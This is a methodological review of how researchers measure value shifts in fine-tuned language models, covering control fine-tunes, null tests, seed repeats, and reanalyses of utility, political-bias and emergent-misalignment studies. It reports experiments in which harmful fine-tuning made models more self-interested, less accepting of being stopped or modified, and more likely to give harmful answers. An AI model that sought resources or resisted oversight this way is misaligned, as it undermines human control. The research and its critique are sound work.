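Kaplan combined most of these checks in one study of small, safety-related shifts. He wrote 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether a model declines resources it doesn't need, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. A third test used 35 harmful requests. His medical fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B all used the same 6,000 questions and differed only in the share of harmful answers, from 0% to 100%, so the 0% version is a closely matched control.

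Every model answered every question twice. Both sets of answers came from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about three points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 models, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero for one model on oversight and for none on harmful requests.

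This is a useful check on the intervals, but 40 models is a small sample. A result of 2 out of 40 is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate from 1% to 17%. Pooling the three tests gives 3 out of 120, which lowers the upper limit to about 7% if the 120 comparisons are independent.

The test also covers only what differs between the two sets of answers, which is the random choice of words and any inconsistency in the scoring. When Kaplan measured the unmodified Qwen model again on a different rented server, its score fell by 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.6. The drop disappeared when he excluded replies that took no position. Some of his comparisons between training sets also used different servers, and he warns against interpreting differences of up to three points in those comparisons. A null test has to repeat everything that varies in the real comparison, including the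 server.

The control fine-tune made a large difference for some traits:

| Qwen3.5-9B | Unmodified | Correct advice | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines self-interest, reasoning on | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Refuses harmful requests, reasoning on | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |
| Declines self-interest, reasoning off | 82.8% | 87.8% | 44.8% |

Compared with the unmodified model, training on harmful advice lowered refusals by 25 points, but training on correct advice alone lowered them by 9. With only 35 requests, that 9-point drop is within the noise. Without reasoning, the drop from correct advice was 31 points, and for Llama it was 19. Without a control, researchers would have attributed the whole drop in each case to the harmful answers. On self-interest without reasoning, correct advice shifted the result in the opposite direction from harmful advice, so a comparison with the unmodified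 model would have understated the harmful data's effect as 38 points instead of 43.

Readings of the models' internal activity needed a control even more. Kaplan measured how far each model's internal state had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. Training Qwen on correct medical advice did not make its answers more self-interested, but it moved this reading about twice as far as adding the harmful content then moved it. The reading evidently responds to fine-tuning of any kind.

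Even a closely matched control may differ in more than the content being tested. In a second experiment, on financial advice, only the risky answers were publicly available, so Kaplan had another model write prudent ones of similar length and tone. Training on the risky advice lowered Llama's score on self-interest by 41 points compared with training on the prudent advice. Some of that difference could come from the habits of the model that wrote the prudent answers, although style would need to have a very large effect to explain all 41 points.

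### A precise measurement that missed the shift

The minimum detectable shift ranged from about 3 to 23 points. It was smallest for self-interest with reasoning on, because the model gave the good answer about 95% of the time, which left little variation in its scores. For harmful requests it was at least 11 points, because that test used only one wording of each question. Kaplan estimates that detecting a five-point shift in self-interest would take 50 to 140 questions for Llama, or for Qwen without reasoning.

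With reasoning off, Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers scored 30.4 points below its control, with an interval from 21 to 40. The most precise measurement, taken on the same model with reasoning on, did not show this change. The model scored 1.2 points below the control, with an equivalence bound of 2.9 points, which by the usual standards is strong evidence that nothing important changed. The shift with reasoning off is 25 times as large, while its standard error is only about four times as large.

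Reasoning raised all the models' scores, including the control's, which left less room for a difference near the top of the scale, but that can't explain most of the gap. Even a little reasoning hid most of the shift, which shrank from 21 points to 5 when Kaplan cut the model's reasoning off after 256 tokens (roughly a few sentences). Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence also seemed to hide part of the shift, but that result is less certain.

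Neither a null test nor a control fine-tune reveals this problem. Both worked correctly with reasoning on, and the bound of 2.9 points is sound in that setting. To claim that training did not change the model's values, a researcher also has to test the model in other settings.

### Why selected effects shrink

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after they showed the clearest shifts in a preliminary run on seven traits. In that run, harmful training lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points and the oversight score by about 16. With newly written questions and reasoning still on, the shifts were 12 and 3 points.

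Some shrinkage was to be expected, because a measured shift is the true shift plus an error, and the largest measured shifts tend to be ones that the error made larger. The interval for the 18-point estimate ran from about 7 to 30, which implies a standard error of about 6. If harmful training had changed none of the seven traits and each measurement had an independent error of that size, the largest apparent drop would still average 8 points.

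A researcher can correct for this in advance by pulling each estimate toward the average of all the traits:

corrected shift = average + τ²/(τ² + SE²) × (measured shift − average)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true shifts across traits. It is usually unknown, but the result here depends little on it. The overall shift in the preliminary run was −2.6 points. With τ anywhere from 6 to 10 points, the formula reduces the 18-point drop to 10 to 14 points, which agrees well with the 12 that Kaplan later found.

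The agreement may be partly luck, because the new questions differed from the old ones and the six-point decline is no larger than its standard error. Still, any paper that tests many topics and reports the biggest shift in its abstract will usually overstate that shift, even if it is real. Testing the selected topic again with new questions, as Kaplan did, gives an estimate without this bias. Reusing the old questions would not remove the bias, because any part of the shift that came from the choice of questions would remain.

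### How much a few seeds can establish

Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with a different seed. On self-interest, Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice shifted by −12.1 points in one run and −12.4 in the other. With 75% harmful advice and reasoning on, the shifts were −1.2 and −2.3. For Llama trained entirely on harmful advice, they were −30.6 and −25.3.

The difference of only 0.3 points within the first pair is a coincidence, because each estimate has a sampling error of about two points and would vary by more than that even if training were perfectly repeatable. Together, the three pairs suggest a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs, including sampling error. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for this figure is 1.3 to 8.2 points. The upper end is similar to the 8 points in the most variable of the seed experiments on mixtures of two groups' opinions.

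The internal readings were much less repeatable. For four of the five traits in the main results, two runs with different seeds differed by 12% to 22% of the full shift caused by harmful training. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. Most studies would report an error bar based on the prompts alone, which would leave out most of the uncertainty.

How much a researcher learns from repeats depends heavily on their number. The table assumes that results from different runs are normally distributed. Its second column gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation between runs, as a multiple of the observed one, s. The third gives the margin of error for the average result. The last column supposes that the researcher has the same number of control runs and shuffles the labels "target" and "control" between runs:

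| Runs of each recipe | True standard deviation | 95% margin for the average | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45s to 32s | ±9.0s | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | ±2.5s | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | ±1.2s | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | ±0.7s | 0.00001 |

Two runs that disagree badly can show that a result is unstable, but agreement between two runs is only weak evidence that it is stable. With three runs of each recipe, a permutation test can't produce a significant result even if every target run shifts further than every control run. The test needs at least four runs of each, which allow a p-value as low as 0.03. A t-test can reach significance with fewer runs, but it assumes a normal distribution, and so few runs don't provide enough data to check that assumption.

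None of this matters much when the shift is very large. If the standard deviation between runs is 8 points, the top of the range in the existing seed experiments, then the gap between one target run and one control run has a standard deviation of 11 points. The 43-point shift in Qwen without reasoning would be nearly four times that, so one run of each is enough to show that the data had an effect, though not how large it was. A 12-point shift could easily be chance. With five runs of each recipe, the standard deviation of the gap between their averages falls to 5 points, and a 12-point shift becomes fairly good evidence of an effect.

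Researchers who can't run every recipe five times can spread their repeats over many recipes. Two runs of one recipe barely constrain the standard deviation between runs, but two runs of each of 20 recipes narrow it to between 0.76 and 1.44 times the estimate, provided the standard deviation is similar across recipes. Domingues and colleagues trained 208 harmful and control models. Repeating 20 of them would have added about a tenth to the training and shown whether chance could explain the outlying secure-code model or the order of the models in the middle of the ranking.

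A series of related datasets can also replace some repeats. Kaplan had only one run each for 90%, 95% and 99% harmful answers, which with reasoning on gave shifts of −8.7, −9.6 and −13.6 points. Any one of these could be due to chance, but three separate runs would be unlikely to err in the same direction by that much. The exact share at which the shift first appears is less certain, somewhere between 75%, where two runs showed no detectable shift, and 90%, which had only one run.

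Repeating a run with a new seed leaves the data unchanged, so it supports claims about that dataset but not about that kind of content in general. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* uses four political and four neutral datasets. Training twenty times on one political dataset and twenty times on its neutral counterpart would measure the difference between those two datasets precisely, but it would still be only one comparison between political and neutral data.

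## Replications and reanalyses of reported values and value shifts

Kaplan retested his own finding with new questions, and other researchers have retested other people's findings. The best-known disputes are about the values of released models rather than the effects of training. They still matter for claims about training because a value shift is the difference between two measurements of a model's values, so it includes any error that differs between them.

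### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. They inferred these rates from the model's choices between outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or some number in another from terminal illness. They asked most questions ten times at temperature 1, with the options in both orders, and pooled the answers.

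To these choices they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each country they drew a curve through the mean utilities of saving different numbers of people, U(N) = a ln N + b. The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. If both curves have the slope a, it equals

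e^((b₁ − b₂)/a)

The slope therefore matters as much as the gap between the countries. Suppose the two variances add up to 1. A model with a slope of 1 has an exchange rate of ten to one if it picks the Japanese patients 99% of the time when the numbers are equal. With a slope of 0.2, the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, and a mild preference for the Japanese patients, picking them 68% of the time, gives the same exchange rate.

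The wording may also have contributed. The model has to choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, without being told what happens to the people in the other option. One reader reran the experiment with the published code but changed each option to state how many people were saved in one group and how many died in the other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The first author, Mantas Mazeika, replied that the original wording already implied this by referring to people who would otherwise die. But he also said that letting the models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to 1, and agreed that the models have no single utility function. Reasoning could do this by weakening the preference between countries or by making the model count the lives, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

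### Letting the model decline to choose

Khan and colleagues suspected that the unequal values came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, presenting every pair of countries in both orders and repeating the comparisons three times. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, the model chose the middle for every pair. On a four-point scale without a middle, it again ranked some countries above others.

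This is a striking result for one model, but it isn't an exact replication. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of fitting exchange rates, so we don't know whether exchange rates fitted to their four-point ratings would have been close to ten to one.

Mazeika and colleagues argue in an appendix that forced-choice questions can still show indifference. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer "A" whichever option is listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered a car or $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when it fell to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders counts this kind of indifference as an even split, and across many models this made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

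The better fit doesn't show that answering "A" expresses indifference. A mechanical habit of picking "A" that decides only close choices would produce the same answers, and averaging would improve the fit just as much. The distinction hardly matters for measuring utilities, since both explanations give an even split.

The appendix answers a different objection from the one Khan and colleagues raised. If GPT-4o had picked by position on every pair of countries, Khan and colleagues' four-point scale would have shown no ranking either, because they too presented each pair in both orders. The model must have broken at least some ties in favour of particular countries. The ranking therefore did not come from a habit of choosing one letter, but the forced format did make a tie-breaking tendency look like a considered trade.

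A model trained not to rank nationalities might answer "No preference" because that is the polite answer, whatever it would do in practice. I think this is a serious possibility. It is harder to dismiss because Mahajan and colleagues measured neutrality rates of 48% to 100% when models compared abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, rather than lives. Qwen-3-8B answered "Depends" to nearly everything, so we learn little when it gives that answer for a particular pair.

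When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the general questions, the models' rankings moved closer to their forced choices in concrete dilemmas, probably because neutral answers help separate strong preferences from weak ones. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to produce a ranking. When only the general questions allowed them, the correlation was higher in more capable models (p = 0.02, 16 models), but this result needs confirming because it was the only one of six such tests to fall below 0.05.

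### Newer models and other contexts

The claim that models choose coherently has held up well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and they predicted at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

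However, any stable ranking would pass this test, including an arbitrary one like those that Blumer and colleagues simulated. High accuracy shows that a model breaks ties consistently in this format, but not that the ranking guides its other behavior. The paper's own subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap".

Evidence on whether the rankings survive a change of context is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typos, with different option labels and in the middle of long software-engineering logs, and the utilities correlated strongly throughout. Their null baseline, randomly generated utilities, is weak. With outcomes as varied as those on the paper's main list, which runs from an asteroid impact to the gift of a kayak, any model that understands the sentences will produce highly correlated rankings, and the order of the countries could change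 completely without lowering the correlation much. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model is deployed shifts its preferences among countries.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* also addresses a problem that any before-and-after study would face. Pairwise choices reveal only differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, and utilities fitted separately in two contexts have no common zero. The paper includes the outcome "no change" in every context and sets its utility to zero. A researcher comparing two checkpoints would need a similar anchor before saying that an outcome's utility had risen.

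The ranking is repeatable under forced choice. However, the figure of ten lives for one does not hold as a general description of GPT-4o's values, because it depends on the wording, on whether the model reasons first and on whether it may decline to choose. It is also not evidence about the effects of post-training, because the main experiments used only chat models and no base models.

### ChatGPT's political lean

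An earlier dispute was about a detail of the prompt, whose effect could not have been corrected by repeating the test. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, collected ChatGPT's own answers to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, along with the answers it gave for an average Democrat and an average Republican. They did this 100 times, shuffling the propositions each time, and averaged the answers using a bootstrap. Across the propositions, ChatGPT's own answers correlated at 0.96 with those it gave for the Democrat and at −0.12 with those it gave for the Republican.

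They also ran a placebo test with 62 politically neutral questions that ChatGPT wrote. ChatGPT's own answers to these questions agreed strongly with both the Democrat's and the Republican's, as they should if the original gap was political.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the study in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that the researchers had tested text-davinci-003, which ChatGPT did not use. When they put the 62 propositions to ChatGPT itself without forcing a choice, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and GPT-3.5 on 33.

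An update to the post credits Colin Fraser with a more damaging point. The prompt asked for the proposition, the model's choice, the average Democrat's choice and the average Republican's choice, in that order. When Fraser swapped the order of the two parties, the model's "opinions" matched the average Republican's most of the time.

This is what we would expect if the model tended to repeat its own answer in the next column. Motoki and colleagues describe shuffling the propositions, but that doesn't change the order of the columns, so all 100 rounds would contain the same error. The regression behind the correlation of 0.96 has a t-value of 35, and it would have had a similarly large one with the order of the parties reversed. The placebo test can't detect the problem either, because all three answers to a neutral question should agree whether the model is imitating people or copying itself.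 The correlations of 0.97 with a Lula supporter in Brazil and 0.98 with a Labour supporter in Britain have the same weakness unless the researchers varied the column order in those tests.

The post gives no counts for the reversal, so it is unclear how much of the original correlation was an artefact. But an association that reverses when two columns are swapped is not evidence of a political lean. The conclusion has other support from Aldahoul and colleagues and from Törnberg and Schimmel, who also found that finished assistants lean left. Neither result depends on asking a model for two parties' answers in the same list.

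### The Washington Post's test

In 2026 the Washington Post reported that GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 80% of its answers to political questions, and both sides in 16.7%. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a reanalysis from the same year, reproduced this result and then removed parts of the set-up one at a time. The Post had told the models to answer in at most 30 words, at a 9th-grade level. It had also included questions on which most Republicans would not give the answer it counted as right-leaning, such as whether the United States should conquer new territories for resources. The reanalysis kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

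| Share of answers giving only the left-leaning side | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the Post | 80% | 43.3% |
| Repeated with the Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with five answers to each of 30 questions, 19 of which remained in the last row. Removing the instructions lowered GPT-5.5's share by 46 points with no change to the model. Even if the effect varied between questions as much as the scale allows, its standard error would be about 16 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop.

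The choice of questions also had a large effect. If the reconstruction is right, GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in 36 of its 55 answers to the 11 discarded questions, compared with 15 of 95 on the rest. All of Claude's one-sided answers were to discarded questions. The 30% rule treats the parties alike, but the article doesn't say whether its author chose the threshold before seeing the results. If a model's five answers to a question are nearly identical, Claude's rate of zero on the remaining questions rests on effectively only 19 observations, and its Wilson interval extends to 17%.

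Some of the instructions mattered in ways nobody would have guessed. "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to have a bigger effect than the 9th-grade level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side. (The difference between the two was within the margin of error.)

The author also had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rescore the answers by a stricter standard, checking whether an answer that mentioned both sides still favoured one. By that standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's still showed at least some preference for the left. These appear to be the same 95 answers per model as in the last row of the table. The share of GPT-5.5's answers counted as biased is therefore 16% or 73%, depending on whether "biased" means leaving out the other side or favouring one side.

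### A shift caused by training

Retesting a shift caused by training takes more work, because someone has to train the model again. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and reported that this reduced political bias and generalised to new scenarios. They built 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes and kept a fifth of the questions for testing. If they split the questions at random, an average outcome in the test set had already appeared in about 55 training questions. That would make it a narrow test of generalisation, with new pairings of outcomes but hardly any new outcomes.

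Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, retested whether emergent misalignment, the shift that Domingues and colleagues studied, occurs and whether it is as easy to undo as reported. They took 6,000 financial questions with risky answers and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases that alternated between risky and safe answers, starting with either. At every 25th checkpoint they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

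As in earlier studies, training on risky financial advice made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Safe examples also seemed at first to correct this misalignment. About 40 were enough to reduce it sharply, and in one set-up the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky training.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, a realigned model could become misaligned again, and they found a similar pattern with medical advice. According to the abstract, the rapid realignment "largely" disappeared. The body of the paper is less clear. It emphasizes a different result, that the second round of risky training now worked, and the caption of the length-matched graph still describes a trend of realignment.

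Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed, but their results seem to me to point partly the other way. Matching the lengths undermined the quick and lasting cure, and the harmful shift, which had not returned in the unmatched data, now returned. The results do weaken the account of its mechanism. An earlier study had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the parameter changes, but in these runs such turns did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. The shift was also specific to the kind of question, with no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a test that uses harmful requests.

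The evidence comes from one model, and the paper reports no repeats with other seeds. Each checkpoint has 400 answers to only eight questions. If 20% of the answers are misaligned and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8 and the standard error is 6.6 points, instead of the 2 points it would be if the answers were independent. This is precise enough to detect a large spike or collapse, but not to compare the smaller changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

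Answer length is a confounder that an ordinary control fine-tune might not remove. The safe data had the same questions and subject as the risky data, but its answers unintentionally differed in length. Kaplan avoided this in his own financial experiment by asking for prudent answers of similar length.

### How often conclusions turn out to be wrong

Researchers can't estimate a replication rate for claims about value shifts from a handful of disputes that attracted attention. A figure is available for a related problem, in which researchers have a language model label texts and then use the labels to test hypotheses. Messing reports that Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that 31% of hypotheses tested with labels from state-of-the-art models led to incorrect conclusions when the choice of model and prompt varied. Someone acting in bad faith could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically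 significant effects by choosing which model and prompt to use.

The 31% comes from labelling texts, so it can't be taken as the share of reported value shifts that are wrong. A before-and-after comparison cancels some of the scoring model's errors, which should make wrong conclusions rarer. But it also adds errors that text labelling doesn't have, because a second training run might have come out differently and a base model may be unable to answer the questions. The rate also depends on the size of the effects. A 43-point shift like Kaplan's will survive almost any choice of judge or prompt, while a three-point shift may disappear after a single change. The 68% is even less like a replication rate, since it measures what someone could do by deliberately searching through the options, not what happens when researchers choose in good faith.

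A reported value shift can replicate and still be wrong. If two teams give the Political Compass Test with the answers in the same order, they can get exactly the same shift while both measuring the model's tendency to pick the first option.
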